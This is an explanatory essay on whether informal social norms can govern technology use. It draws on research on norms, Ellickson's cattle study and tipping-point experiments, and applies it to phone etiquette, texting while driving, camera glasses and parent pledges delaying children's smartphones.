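# Can informal social norms rather than law govern how people use AI?

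## How informal norms govern behaviour

Social norms are the informal rules that govern how people behave in groups. They cover dress, queues, noise, gifts, table manners and much else that no statute mentions, and people enforce them with looks, gossip, refusals and, in bad cases, exclusion. Norms often form around a new technology before laws do, as they have with artificial intelligence. People use AI to write to their friends and to do their jobs, and some use AI companions, which are programs built for continuing friendship, romance or emotional support. Other people openly judge these uses. In January 2023 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI would bring tools that need legal regulation and "social norms that have yet to be worked out" (quoted in Baronchelli, 2023, *Shaping New Norms for AI*).

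Lawyers, economists and philosophers have studied for decades how far informal norms can substitute for law. Most of this work concerns subjects unrelated to computing, such as stray cattle and the ownership of dead whales.

### What makes a rule a social norm

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential definition, detailed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a social norm exists where people prefer to follow a rule provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation). They must also believe that enough others think people ought to follow it, and may sanction those who don't (a normative expectation). How many count as "enough" varies from person to person. Some parents would keep a smartphone from their child if a few families in the class did the same, while others would do so only if nearly all did.

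Four people in an office might each wash their own mug after lunch for different reasons. Ada does it from habit, without thinking about what her colleagues do. Ben thinks it wrong to leave work for others and would wash up even if nobody else did. Carla washes up because the others do and would think badly of anyone who did not. Dev has read the hygiene regulations and fears a fine. Only Carla is following a social norm, though nobody could tell this from watching them at the sink. If colleagues start leaving their mugs and nobody minds, Carla soon stops washing hers, while the other three carry on.

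McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey for legal scholars, also distinguish norms from conventions. They define a norm as regular behaviour that rests at least partly on beliefs about right and wrong, and call other regularities conventions. Driving on the right starts as a convention, because drivers only need to match one another. It soon becomes a norm, as people come to regard a driver on the left as immoral as well as foolish.

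### Etiquette, community rules and stigma

Etiquette consists of norms of considerate conduct in the company of others, and breaking them usually brings nothing worse than a disapproving look. A community rule is a norm that a group has written down and enforces on its own members without the state. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, give table manners and country-club regulations as examples of norms that stand apart from law. Table manners are a form of etiquette that nobody is in charge of, while country-club regulations are community rules that a committee can enforce by excluding people.

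A community loses its power over members who leave. Baronchelli notes that a university can punish students under its own code but cannot keep them from moving to a university with other rules. Breaches can also be hard to see, even when the rule is written down. By 2023 several leading scientific publishers had ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author of a paper, and some wanted authors to disclose any use of it. Anyone can check a list of authors, but undisclosed help with the text is harder to detect, and Baronchelli considers the difficulty of verifying compliance the main weakness of such policies.

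Stigma is disapproval that attaches to a kind of person, not only to an act, and lowers that person's standing. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Stigma* (1963) gave the term its modern use, described it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". Bruce Link and Jo Phelan's *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001) describes how people label a difference, tie the label to an unfavourable stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and deny the labelled group status and opportunities. Link and Phelan call this stigma only where the people doing it have the power to put it into effect.

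Someone who breaks a rule of etiquette can settle the matter by apologising, but an apology doesn't remove a stigma, so many stigmatised people hide instead. Goffman distinguished people whose stigma is visible from those who can conceal it, and wrote at length about the work of concealing it. Even a stigma that people fear greatly can therefore fail to stop the behaviour, because they may continue it in secret, where friends and doctors can't help them.

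Disapproval need not be deliberate. Posner and Rasmusen list six kinds of sanction, one of which is informational. Breaking a norm reveals something about the person, such as laziness, and others revise their opinion of that person without meaning to punish anybody.

### Norms among other constraints

In *The Law of the Horse*, an article about governing the early internet, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) names four things that regulate behaviour: law, norms, markets and architecture. Architecture here means the way people have built the physical world or a piece of software. All four regulate smoking. Statutes ban it in restaurants, other guests frown at it, taxes and prices make it expensive, and the nicotine content of a cigarette makes it hard to stop.

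These constraints can conflict, so a norm of restraint is unlikely to succeed when a product's design makes restraint difficult and its maker earns more when users don't restrain themselves. Law can also work through the other three constraints by taxing a product, requiring a different design, or changing a norm through a statute that declares what conduct is right.

The best-known evidence on whether norms can govern behaviour almost alone concerns stray cattle. In 1982 Robert Ellickson, then a law professor at Stanford, interviewed landowners in Shasta County, in northern California. The county's elected board decides, area by area, whether land is "open range", where a rancher generally owes nothing for damage that stray cattle do on unfenced land, or "closed range", where the rancher is liable for all of it. The board had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945. In a well-known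 economics parable, a rancher and a farmer use the legal rule, whatever it is, as the starting point for bargaining.

In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) found that the neighbours ignored the rule. Whichever kind of range they lived on, all but a few thought that owners should keep their animals off other people's grass. Someone who found a stray telephoned its owner, who apologised and came to fetch it. Both sides wrote off small losses because they believed these would balance out. In most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

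Sanctions backed up the civility. The mildest was gossip, which worked on families who had lived there for generations and meant to stay. People also drove a repeat offender's cattle to a place that was very inconvenient for the owner, and six landowners told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill trespassing animals, which is a crime in California. Informal enforcement has no rules of evidence and no limit on how severe the penalty can be.

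Informal enforcement can fail against someone who does not care what the neighbours think, as it did with a large rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. His neighbours complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would care more about the opinion of other ranchers, but he did not. One neighbour eventually sued, and Ellis's insurer paid $300 in damages and $100 in lawyer's fees to settle. That neighbour also led a campaign to have the board close the range. The law played some part even in ordinary cases. One county supervisor used to gather the ranchers of an area and advise them to put pressure on an offender or risk a closure.

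Ellickson argues that the system held for nearly everyone else because rural neighbours deal with one another on many fronts, such as water, fences, social events and the volunteer fire department, and expect to go on doing so for years. Each keeps a rough mental account of who owes whom and has ways to enforce those debts. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) generalised this, proposing that informal control works in a close-knit group, meaning one whose continuing relationships give every member enough power and information to discipline the others.

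Such a group need not live in one place. Whalers of several nations hunted across the world's oceans, yet they had settled rules for deciding who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. They often met at sea and sailed from a few ports where word of misconduct spread. When the American industry began to decline, and captains could expect fewer future dealings with each other, they took more of their disputes to court. This fits the idea that informal norms depend on continuing relationships, though Ellickson calls it only a "scrap of evidence".

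Ellickson hypothesizes that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that increase their members' combined wealth. He does not predict that these norms will protect outsiders. The three main whaling rules determined who owned a whale but did not limit how many whales a ship could take. Members may also be less equal than Ellickson assumes. *Beastly Neighbors*, a critical review of his later book, raises this objection about ranchers and farmers.

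### Esteem, guilt and the chance of being seen

Whoever confronts someone who breaks a norm bears the awkwardness or risk, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour, so everyone has a reason to leave it to someone else. A second norm requiring people to punish offenders has the same problem, because someone has to enforce that norm too.

McAdams (1997), in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, argues that people can enforce norms by withholding esteem. This works as a sanction because people want others to think well of them, and it takes no effort to impose. A norm can arise this way if people broadly agree that the behaviour deserves disapproval, if there is some risk that others will detect it, and if people generally know both. Even a weak desire for esteem can produce strong norms, because as more people comply, the remaining offenders stand out more and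 lose more esteem. Legal protection of privacy impedes these norms because it makes violations harder to detect.

Disapproval is one of several motives. McAdams and Rasmusen separate it from guilt, which people feel on breaking their own moral principles whether or not anyone knows. Secrecy defeats disapproval and does nothing to guilt. They also expect people to break a norm more often when the gain from doing so rises and the guilt stays the same. They do not write down a formula, but a simple inequality condenses the account. A person obeys a norm when

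*p* × *S* + *g* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that others see the breach, *S* is the cost of their sanction, *g* is the guilt the person expects to feel, and *B* is the gain from breaking the norm.

Some invented numbers illustrate Carla's choice about the mug. Leaving it dirty saves her 5 units of trouble, but she would feel 2 units of guilt, and her colleagues' disapproval would do her 20 units of harm if someone saw her. At lunchtime the chance of being seen is 80 per cent, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 20 + 2 = 18, far more than 5, and she washes the mug. At eight in the evening the chance is 5 per cent, so the expected harm is only 0.05 × 20 + 2 = 3, and she leaves it in the sink.

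She breaks the norm when the chance of being seen falls below 15 per cent. To keep her honest in the evening through disapproval alone, colleagues would have to more than treble it, from 20 units to over 60. Raising her guilt from 2 to a little over 4 would have the same effect. If the gain rose from 5 to 19, she would break the norm even at noon, in front of everybody. A norm against using a product may therefore fail if the product becomes much more useful.

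Bicchieri and Alex Chavez tested the role of visibility in a 2010 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One player proposed how to divide $10, and if the other player rejected the offer, both got nothing. The proposer could choose $5 each, $8 for the proposer and $2 for the other player, or a coin toss between those two divisions. Most participants believed that others considered both the even split and the coin toss fair.

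Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know they had done so. In another version, the other player saw only the resulting division and could not tell whether the proposer had chosen it or it had come from a coin toss. The $8 and $2 division then became the most common choice, even though proposers knew just as well what others thought fair.

The inequality makes people look more calculating than they are. Many follow a norm even when they are completely anonymous, and Bicchieri suggests that they do so by default, dropping the norm only when it has plainly become too burdensome. The sanction also varies. If half the office stops washing up, Carla risks less disapproval and perhaps feels less guilt.

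### How norms form and collapse

A norm rests on people's expectations of one another, so it can disappear quickly once those expectations change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community that a large band of thieves moves into. People stop expecting honesty and soon see no reason to practise it. Harm alone does not end a norm. Corruption can persist even when it brings a society close to ruin, because each official and citizen still expects the others to keep taking part.

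Expectations can also be wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. In a 1972 study, every landlord the researchers interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A norm can survive in this way with hardly any real supporters. A norm can also fail to form against a practice that many people dislike, because each assumes that nobody else minds. Publishing what people really think is a simple remedy in both cases, but only where the hidden agreement exists.

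When people do hold the views they appear to hold, a norm changes only if some people abandon it first. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many people that takes in an artificial setting in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random, showed each pair a picture of a face, and asked both players to type a name for it. Players earned money if they typed the same name as their partner and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own pair's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

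The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the players, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. In all five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, the new name won a majority. In one matched pair of groups, the new name failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

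A quarter of a group can move the rest because people judge from limited experience. Suppose that players adopt whichever name most of their last twelve partners used, which is close to the memory length that fitted the participants' choices. If 25 per cent of partners always use the new name, it will come up in seven or more of any twelve meetings about 1.4 per cent of the time. At 15 per cent, the figure falls to about 0.07 per cent. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to switch, so above some threshold the new name keeps spreading, while below it the few who switched drift back. Longer memories raise that threshold, though in the researchers' model it stayed well below half.

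Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. Earlier simulations had suggested 10 per cent, and observers of women's entry into male-dominated institutions had proposed 30 or 40. The players had no emotional attachment to the old name, but adding a bias towards the established choice to the model only slightly increased the size of the minority required.

A bigger obstacle to applying the result is that the name of a face is a convention in McAdams and Rasmusen's sense. The players faced a coordination problem, in which each person would change if enough others did, and once the majority had moved, the rest did better by following it. A norm that asks people to give up something useful lacks this incentive, because cheating may be more profitable than ever when everyone else has stopped. Committed minorities can also be hired. The researchers point to evidence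 that the Chinese government pays people to steer conversations on social media, and a company could try the same with the norms around its product.

Baronchelli, one of the experimenters, expects rival norms to compete for a long time before one suddenly wins, and the winner may not be the best. He also argues that AI changes much faster than norms usually form. People may therefore be using a new kind of chatbot by the time they agree on how to treat the old one.

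### What to ask of a norm

Whether a norm governs a technology in practice depends on the answers to a few questions, which are the same for a phone at dinner, a bet on a football match and an AI companion.

- What exactly is forbidden, and do people agree on it? A norm against "too much" of something leaves each person to decide who has broken it.
- Who can see a breach? It may be a whole train carriage, a spouse, the company that runs the software, or nobody.
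- What does a breach cost the person who commits it, and does that person care about the opinion of those who impose the cost?
- Who profits from breaches? Nobody in Shasta County made a living from other people's stray cattle. A firm that earns more whenever a customer ignores a norm can turn prices, design and advertising against it.
- Did behaviour change, and did harm? People can obey in public and carry on in private, or give up one product for a worse one, and a stigma can add an injury of its own.

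## Manners for phones and camera glasses in public

People began carrying mobile phones before they had agreed on manners for using them. The manners that developed work better in some situations than in others, depending on who is harmed by a breach and whether that person can object. A friend at dinner can complain about a phone on the spot. A cyclist whom a texting driver may hit faces far greater harm but has no say in what the driver does. A stranger in front of someone wearing camera glasses may not object because they may not know they are being recorded.

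### Phones in company

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views on Mobile Etiquette* (2015) reports a mid-2014 survey of 3,217 US adults. In it, 82 per cent said that using phones in a group hurt the conversation at least occasionally, yet 89 per cent of phone owners had used theirs at the last gathering they attended. About three-quarters accepted phone use in the street and on public transport, but only 38 per cent accepted it in restaurants and 5 per cent in meetings.

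These figures make people look more hypocritical than they were, because "using a phone" covers both photographing the birthday cake and reading email under the table, and only the second is likely to annoy the host. Much of the phone use had to do with the gathering: 45 per cent had posted a picture or video of it, and 38 per cent had looked up something they thought would interest the group. Only 30 per cent gave a reason that amounted to withdrawing from the group, such as having lost interest in what the others were doing.

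Two YouGov polls of US citizens allow a closer comparison. *Screen Time* (2025) asked respondents where they found it unacceptable to look at a smartphone. *Phone Use* (2025) asked a different sample how often they checked their own. The right-hand column below leaves out people who never do the activity or didn't know.

| Setting | Call looking at a phone unacceptable | Check their own at least once |
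|---|---|---|
| With a friend | 49% | 74% |
| At a meal (with family in the left column, with anyone in the right) | 71% | 60% |
| In a meeting at work | 76% | 38% |
| On a date | 79% | 45% |

Fewer people check their phones in the settings where more people disapprove. Disapproval could be restraining them, or people could be readier to disapprove of what they don't do anyway. Many people still do what they disapprove of. Of everyone polled, 53 per cent check a phone at least once at a meal with others, and 71 per cent disapprove of doing so at a family dinner. These figures add up to 124 per cent, so if the two kinds of meal were the same, at least 24 per cent of people would both disapprove of checking a phone and do it. Older people are more likely to disapprove and less likely to check. Among people under 30, 54 per cent disapprove of phones at a family dinner, and only 15 per cent never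 check theirs at a shared meal. Among those aged 65 and over, the figures are 88 and 57 per cent.

"Phubbing", from "phone" and "snubbing", means ignoring a companion in favour of a phone. The word came from a 2012 campaign by an Australian dictionary. Chotpitayasunondh and Douglas (2016), in *How “phubbing” becomes the norm*, suggest that the habit spreads by reciprocity. Someone whose companion picks up a phone picks up their own, in retaliation or just for something to do. When this happens often enough, everyone comes to see it as normal.

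To test a version of this, the two psychologists asked 251 people, most of them young, how much they phubbed others, how much others phubbed them, and how normal they thought it was. A person one standard deviation above average in phubbing others was typically 0.58 standard deviations above average in being phubbed. Phubbing and being phubbed were both weakly associated with seeing it as normal (0.19 and 0.15), and together they accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in that view.

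The data fit the reciprocity account but do not establish it. Everyone answered only once, so there is no way to tell who picked up a phone first, and heavy phone users may have friends like themselves. The measure of what is normal also combines how common people found phubbing with whether they thought it appropriate. People had come to expect phubbing but still thought it rude. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers averaged about 3.7 for the three questions on how familiar and typical it was, and about 2 for the two questions on whether it was appropriate in the respondent's own view and in other people's.

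In a later experiment by the same pair, described in the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, phubbing threatened people's sense of belonging and self-esteem regardless of how typical and acceptable they considered it.

In *Smartphone use undermines enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions*, Dwyer, Kushlev and Dunn tested how much phones at the table spoil a meal. They invited 304 people to eat at a café in Vancouver in groups of three to five friends or relatives, and used a survey question to hide the study's purpose. Half the groups, chosen at random, were to receive the question by text, so they had to keep their phones on the table with the sound or vibration on. The other half got the question on paper and put their phones on silent in a container. Video recordings showed that people with phones on the table used them for 11 per cent of the meal on average,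 compared with 1 per cent for those whose phones were put away.

Diners with phones felt more distracted than those without and rated their enjoyment lower, at 4.98 out of 7 compared with 5.36. They also reported slightly more boredom, although the researchers had expected phones to relieve it. The two groups hardly differed in how close they felt to the others. Averaged over all the outcomes, the harm was small, about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

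Companions have little reason to make a scene over a harm that small, so it is unsurprising that they rarely do more than sigh at phubbing. In the experiment, everyone at a table gave up their phone at once, so nobody had to watch someone else scroll. That seldom happens unless someone arranges it. A host can do so by collecting phones at the door, but one guest who privately decides to behave well can't stop the others from scrolling.

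### Quiet carriages and Japanese trains

People follow phone manners more consistently on Japanese trains. Passengers text, read and play games, but they seldom make calls, and they keep their phones on silent, a setting called "manner mode" in Japan. The railways repeatedly ask for this in recorded announcements and on posters, and fines play little part. They also revise the request when circumstances change. Operators around Tokyo used to ask passengers to switch phones off near the priority seats, partly out of concern for people with pacemakers, but in 2015 they narrowed the request to crowded trains.

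Quiet carriages in other countries rely on similar support. Amtrak, the US passenger railway, introduced its quiet cars after commuters on an early train from Philadelphia to Washington asked a conductor in 2000 for a car without phone calls. The sign on the wall lets anyone who wants to complain point to the railway's rule instead of defending their own taste. Elsewhere, a complainer can be less sure of support. In Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder*, a survey from November 2024, 59 per cent said that playing music aloud in public was rarely or never acceptable, but 32 per cent said it was sometimes fine.

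Trains also suit this kind of etiquette. Everyone in the carriage can hear a call, so a breach is never secret. Neither the caller nor the other passengers can get off until the next stop, so the caller has to stay among the people they have irritated. The norm is also easy to follow, since a passenger can send a message instead of calling, or move to another carriage. A norm that required people to put their phones away for the whole journey would be much harder to maintain. However, the evidence for Japanese passengers' good manners comes more from common observation than from measurement, and it is hard to separate the effect of the announcements from that of wider Japanese habits of quiet in public.

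### Phones at the wheel

The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed 2,699 US drivers in the summer of 2025 for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by motoring clubs. Ninety-three per cent called typing messages while driving very or extremely dangerous, and 94 per cent believed that people important to them would disapprove of it, but 28 per cent had done it in the previous 30 days.

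| Behaviour | Expect disapproval | Think police likely to catch a driver | Did it in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving when possibly over the alcohol limit | 97% | 63% | 7% |
| Scrolling through social media | 98% | 39% | 10% |
| Typing or sending a message | 94% | 37% | 28% |
| Holding a phone to talk | 85% | 41% | 32% |
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 83% | 62% | 48% |

In these examples, drivers are less likely to do what others condemn more, however likely they think they are to be caught. They consider a speeder about as likely to get caught as a drunk driver, yet nearly half of them speed. The pattern isn't perfect, since 20 per cent had driven while struggling to stay awake, even though 98 per cent expect disapproval for it. Opportunity matters too, because nearly every driver has a phone on every trip, while many have not been drinking.

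The 28 per cent figure may also understate how much the norm against texting restrains people, because most of those drivers texted only once or a few times in the month, and only about 3 per cent of all drivers did so fairly often or regularly. But people tend to under-report behaviour they are ashamed of.

A driver who cares what family and friends think can still text at the wheel, because they are usually not in the car. In the inequality from the previous section, the sanction is large, but there is almost no chance that anyone who could impose it will see the breach. Drivers in the next lane may notice, but they soon drive away.

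Seeing other drivers use their phones weakens the norm against it. Eighty-eight per cent said drivers in their neighbourhood used phones at the wheel at least sometimes, and those who thought risky driving was common nearby were more likely to admit to it themselves. Many drivers also seem to think the danger applies mainly to other people. Sixty per cent believed they handled distractions better than other drivers, and only 6 per cent believed they handled them worse. A driver who believes he handles distractions better can sincerely condemn texting and still feel little guilt about sending one quick reply.

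Eighty-three per cent of drivers support a law against holding a phone to talk at the wheel, perhaps because they doubt one another's restraint. Many US states already have one, with mixed results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied Arizona, where from 2019 police could warn drivers for holding a phone, and from 2021 could fine them. It compared Arizona with neighbouring Nevada, where an older law banned texting and handheld calls. The data came from roadside observers and insurers' safe-driving apps, which record when a driver picks up or moves the phone.

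According to IIHS's *Arizona’s ‘no holding’ law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025), app users were spending 26 per cent less time on handheld calls by 2024, but typing and scrolling did not fall. Observers also saw a drop in calls, but it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Meanwhile, the state police were issuing about a quarter fewer warnings and a third fewer fines than in 2021.

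Visibility may partly explain the difference between calls and typing. An officer, or anyone else, can see a phone held to an ear, but a phone in the lap is hard to spot from outside the car. Drivers could also easily replace handheld calls by talking through the car's speakers, while scrolling has no hands-free version that most people would want.

Stronger laws against phone use while driving have reduced crashes in some places. *The association between strengthened cellphone laws and police-reported rear-end crash rates* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2023) compared three western states that extended their phone bans in 2017 with two controls, Colorado and Idaho. Because police records often miss distraction as a cause, the study counted rear-end crashes, the type whose risk rises most with phone use, as IIHS's *More sweeping cellphone laws reduce crash rates* explains. Rear-end crashes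 with injuries fell by 8.8 per cent in Oregon and 10.9 per cent in Washington relative to the controls, but didn't change in California.

Reagan and colleagues think that differences in wording, enforcement and penalties may account for this. They also suggest that a ban on nearly all handheld use made it clearer to drivers that the behaviour was unacceptable. Legal scholars call this an expressive effect, meaning that a law's message about right conduct changes behaviour, apart from its penalties. The crash figures cannot show whether drivers responded to that message or to the fear of a fine. Drivers already condemned texting before most of these laws existed, so they had less to learn from them. In Arizona, where enforcement declined, the law's message alone did not stop people typing.

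### Google Glass

Google Glass was a spectacle frame with a camera and a tiny screen above the right eye. Google began selling it to selected US buyers in 2013 for $1,500. In March 2013, before those buyers had received it, the 5 Point Café, a bar in Seattle, announced that it would not admit customers wearing it. The owner said this was partly a joke, but other bars and restaurants followed. People called wearers "Glassholes", and in early 2014 Google published advice to its customers on how to avoid becoming one.

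The nickname shows how disapproval of an act can turn into stigma. Most wearers were not filming most of the time, but bystanders couldn't tell, so the stigma attached to anyone wearing the device. Enforcement was rough, as Ellickson found it was among the ranchers. In January 2014 federal agents questioned a man for hours after he wore Glass to a cinema in Columbus, Ohio. He had fitted it with prescription lenses and said he had switched it off, and the agents found no recording of the film. Later that year the Alamo Drafthouse cinema chain banned the device, and the trade associations of US studios and cinemas adopted a general ban on wearable recording devices during films. The cinemas were more worried about piracy than about other customers' privacy.

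Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. Glass had other problems besides ridicule. It cost more than most phones, its battery ran down quickly when it recorded video, and it did little that a phone could not. Google had also heavily publicized what was really a prototype.

Two later products help to show how much those other problems mattered, because both apparently failed without facing much stigma. From 2017 Google sold a version of Glass to factories and warehouses, where an employer had asked for the device and nobody was likely to mock it, but it gave up that version too in 2023. In 2016 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched Spectacles, brightly coloured $130 sunglasses with a camera and a ring of lights that showed when they were recording. They met much less hostility than Glass, but Snap soon wrote off about $40 million, largely for unsold stock.

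### Smart glasses that look ordinary

Meta, the owner of Facebook, and EssilorLuxottica, the company that makes Ray-Bans, instead made their first camera glasses look almost exactly like normal Ray-Bans. Those glasses, released in 2021 from $299, also sold poorly. Sales took off only after a 2023 model brought a better camera and, soon afterwards, an AI assistant that could answer questions about what the wearer was looking at. EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025.

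Sales were still rising in 2026, though more slowly as the year went on. *263 Prozent mehr KI-Brillen* (2026), a paid advertisement on a German finance site, cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that worldwide shipments of AI glasses were 263 per cent higher in the first half of the year than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) says that in October EssilorLuxottica reported 20 per cent growth in wearables revenue, which includes its hearing glasses. The company's total revenue grew by 7.2 per cent in the third quarter on the same basis, according to its press release in 24matins' *EssilorLuxottica* (2026).

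trend.at's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026) likewise describes sales of the Meta glasses as slowing after a strong start to the year. A slowdown after such rapid growth could have many causes, including competition and the exhaustion of the keenest buyers, and these sales figures give no reason to blame stigma.

In Pew's November 2024 survey, 74 per cent of US adults said that taking a photo or video of someone without asking was rarely or never acceptable, nearly as many as said so about smoking around other people. The figure was 78 per cent among women and 69 per cent among men. The norm that Glass wearers faced therefore still has wide support, but it has become much harder to enforce. People could recognise Glass from across a room, but they have to look closely at Ray-Ban camera glasses to notice the lens. A cinema or bar that bans the new glasses has to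 check everyone's glasses and may have to ask a short-sighted customer to take theirs off.

Ridicule did not stop camera glasses, though it may have delayed them. Eight years passed between the end of consumer Glass and the first model that sold well. Most of that delay probably had other causes, because cameras, batteries and speech recognition all improved in that time, and products that attracted less scorn than Glass also failed. The backlash may have had more influence on design. A company that had seen what happened to Glass had good reason to make its own camera glasses hard to recognise, and doing so protected its customers from the scorn of people they might film.

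Bystanders must rely on a small light on the frame that comes on when the glasses are recording. Meta designed its glasses not to record if the wearer covers the light, but in October 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling it for $60 a pair. The light also gives bystanders little information about what will happen to the pictures. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to a face-search service and, within moments, found the names and other details of strangers on the Boston subway.

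The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has recommended clearer recording indicators, EconoTimes reports. Japan has long used an audible one. Its phone makers and networks agreed, without a law, to sell camera phones with a shutter sound that the owner cannot turn off, so that people could hear when someone was secretly photographing them, even if they weren't looking. People can avoid the sound by buying a phone abroad or installing a silent camera app.

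## Parents who agree to delay their children's smartphones

Japan's phone makers and networks could agree on a shutter sound because there were few of them. Parents who want to keep smartphones from young children need to agree with dozens of other families, because a parent who refuses alone may cut the child off from the group chats where classmates make plans. Most British children own a smartphone by the end of primary school. In autumn 2024, four in ten children aged 8 and 9 had one, as did 58 per cent of 10-year-olds and 89 per cent of 11-year-olds, according to survey figures from the regulator Ofcom cited in the economist Gregory Veramendi's *Smartphones and children's mental health* (2026).

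Many parents would delay giving their child a smartphone if enough other parents did, so they face a coordination problem. A child gains less from a smartphone when few classmates have one, because there is hardly anyone to message, whereas a driver who texts gains as much whether or not other drivers refrain. An agreement among parents can therefore work by reducing the gain from breaking it, with little need for punishment. Some gain remains, since games and videos appeal even to a child whose friends have no phones.

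### A class of thirty families

In a hypothetical class of 30 families, each family will delay buying their child a smartphone only if a certain number of the others do.

| Families | Others who must delay before they will | Total delaying once they join |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 9 | 15 | 24 |
| 6 | Will not delay in any case | 24 |

Parents can find out which children already have phones, but not which families intend to wait. If everyone guesses that only two other families will wait, the three most determined families delay and the other 27 buy phones, even though 24 families would have been content to wait.

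A public list of signatories changes how many families delay, even though each family's preferences stay the same. The first three families sign. Five more sign when they see three names, and another seven sign when they see eight. With 15 names on the list, the nine most cautious families join too. The agreement is then fairly stable, because each of those nine can see 23 others delaying and would continue even if eight of them gave up.

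Starting such an agreement is harder. If one of the first three families buys a phone, the list stops at two names, because the next five families will sign only once they see three. Two classes with almost identical parents can therefore have very different results, with 24 families delaying in one class and only two in the other. One solution is a pledge that binds nobody until enough people have signed. With a minimum of 16 signatures, all 23 remaining willing families could sign at once, knowing that they would have to delay only if at least 15 others did too. The American campaign Wait Until 8th has used this kind of pledge, with a minimum of ten families in a year group.

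### Greystones

Greystones, a seaside town of 22,000 people south of Dublin, adopted a shared code in 2023. Rachel Harper, the principal of one of its primary schools, had noticed more children crying at the school gates after the Covid lockdowns, and colleagues at other schools in the town told her that some pupils slept badly or refused to come to school. More than half of the roughly 800 parents who answered a survey from the schools said their children were anxious, according to The Star's *An Irish village lifts together to free children from phones* (2026). After a public meeting in a local theatre, the parents' associations of all eight primary schools in the area adopted the code, and the eight principals signed a letter supporting it.

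Parents who signed agreed not to buy their child a smart device before secondary school, which most Irish children start at about 12. *It Takes A Village*, on St Patrick's National School's website, extends this to tablets and to apps such as Snapchat and WhatsApp. Harper, who runs the school, told The Irish Times that she had no objection to a simple phone for contacting a child after school. Seventy per cent of parents signed. The code was voluntary, so a family that bought a smartphone anyway risked only disapproval.

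The agreement also changed what parents believed about one another. Harper said parents had been "silently concerned" and afraid of seeming overprotective, and were relieved to find that others felt the same (ITV News, *Parents in Irish town unite to say no*, 2023). This sounds like pluralistic ignorance. Parents can also misjudge how common smartphones are, and published Irish figures differ. The Star gives an average age of about 9 for a firstborn child's first smartphone, while *Restriction or Resilience?* (Reynolds, Esfandiari and O'Higgins Norman, 2025) cites an average of 11.7 for children generally.

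Three years on, parents in Greystones said the pressure to buy a smartphone before the end of primary school had almost gone. Harper believes parents would have got bored of the code without some effort to renew it. In The Irish Times' *‘You don’t need a smartphone to be cool’*, she credits this renewal to 16-year-olds who visit the primary schools to talk about life online; younger children listen to them more readily than to teachers.

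These reports come mostly from people who support the scheme. The evaluation *It Takes A Village Report* (2025) used interviews, focus groups and records of the scheme's activities over a short period. Those methods are better for learning how families felt about the code than for measuring whether children became less anxious.

The government took up the idea within months, partly because two ministers were fathers in the town and had spoken at the public meeting. Norma Foley, then education minister, told Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2023) that every primary school would receive guidelines for parents who wanted a similar agreement. In May 2024 six mobile operators with over 95 per cent of the Irish market backed the policy. The Irish Times' *Mobile operators pledge not to sell smartphones to under 13s* (2024) adds that the government would consider a law against selling phones to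 children if the operators did not keep their word. By then, parents' associations at dozens of schools in other counties had adopted their own codes.

### The Parent Pact

The British campaign began in February 2024, when Daisy Greenwell wrote on Instagram that her eight-year-old's classmates were starting to get smartphones and that she wanted other parents to hold out with her. She and a friend, Clare Fernyhough, set up a WhatsApp group for those who replied, and within 24 hours it was full, with 1,023 members. Greenwell and her husband later founded the organisation Smartphone Free Childhood.

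That September it launched the Parent Pact, an online pledge not to give a child a smartphone before 14 or social media before 16. By early 2026, more than 165,000 parents from over 15,600 schools had signed. Parents can see how many families have signed at their child's school and in their child's year group. The organisers say parents sign more to show those families they are not alone than to bind themselves.

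The most striking results come from Cunningham Hill, a pair of linked primary schools in St Albans, north of London. Smartphone ownership in the final primary year, when pupils are 10 or 11, fell from 75 to 12 per cent within a year. The head told Veramendi that ownership was 3 per cent in the following year's class. Nationally, 73 per cent of children that age had a smartphone. *When we saw how damaging social media was for our pupils* (Bancroft, 2025) gives the first fall as 68 to 7 per cent.

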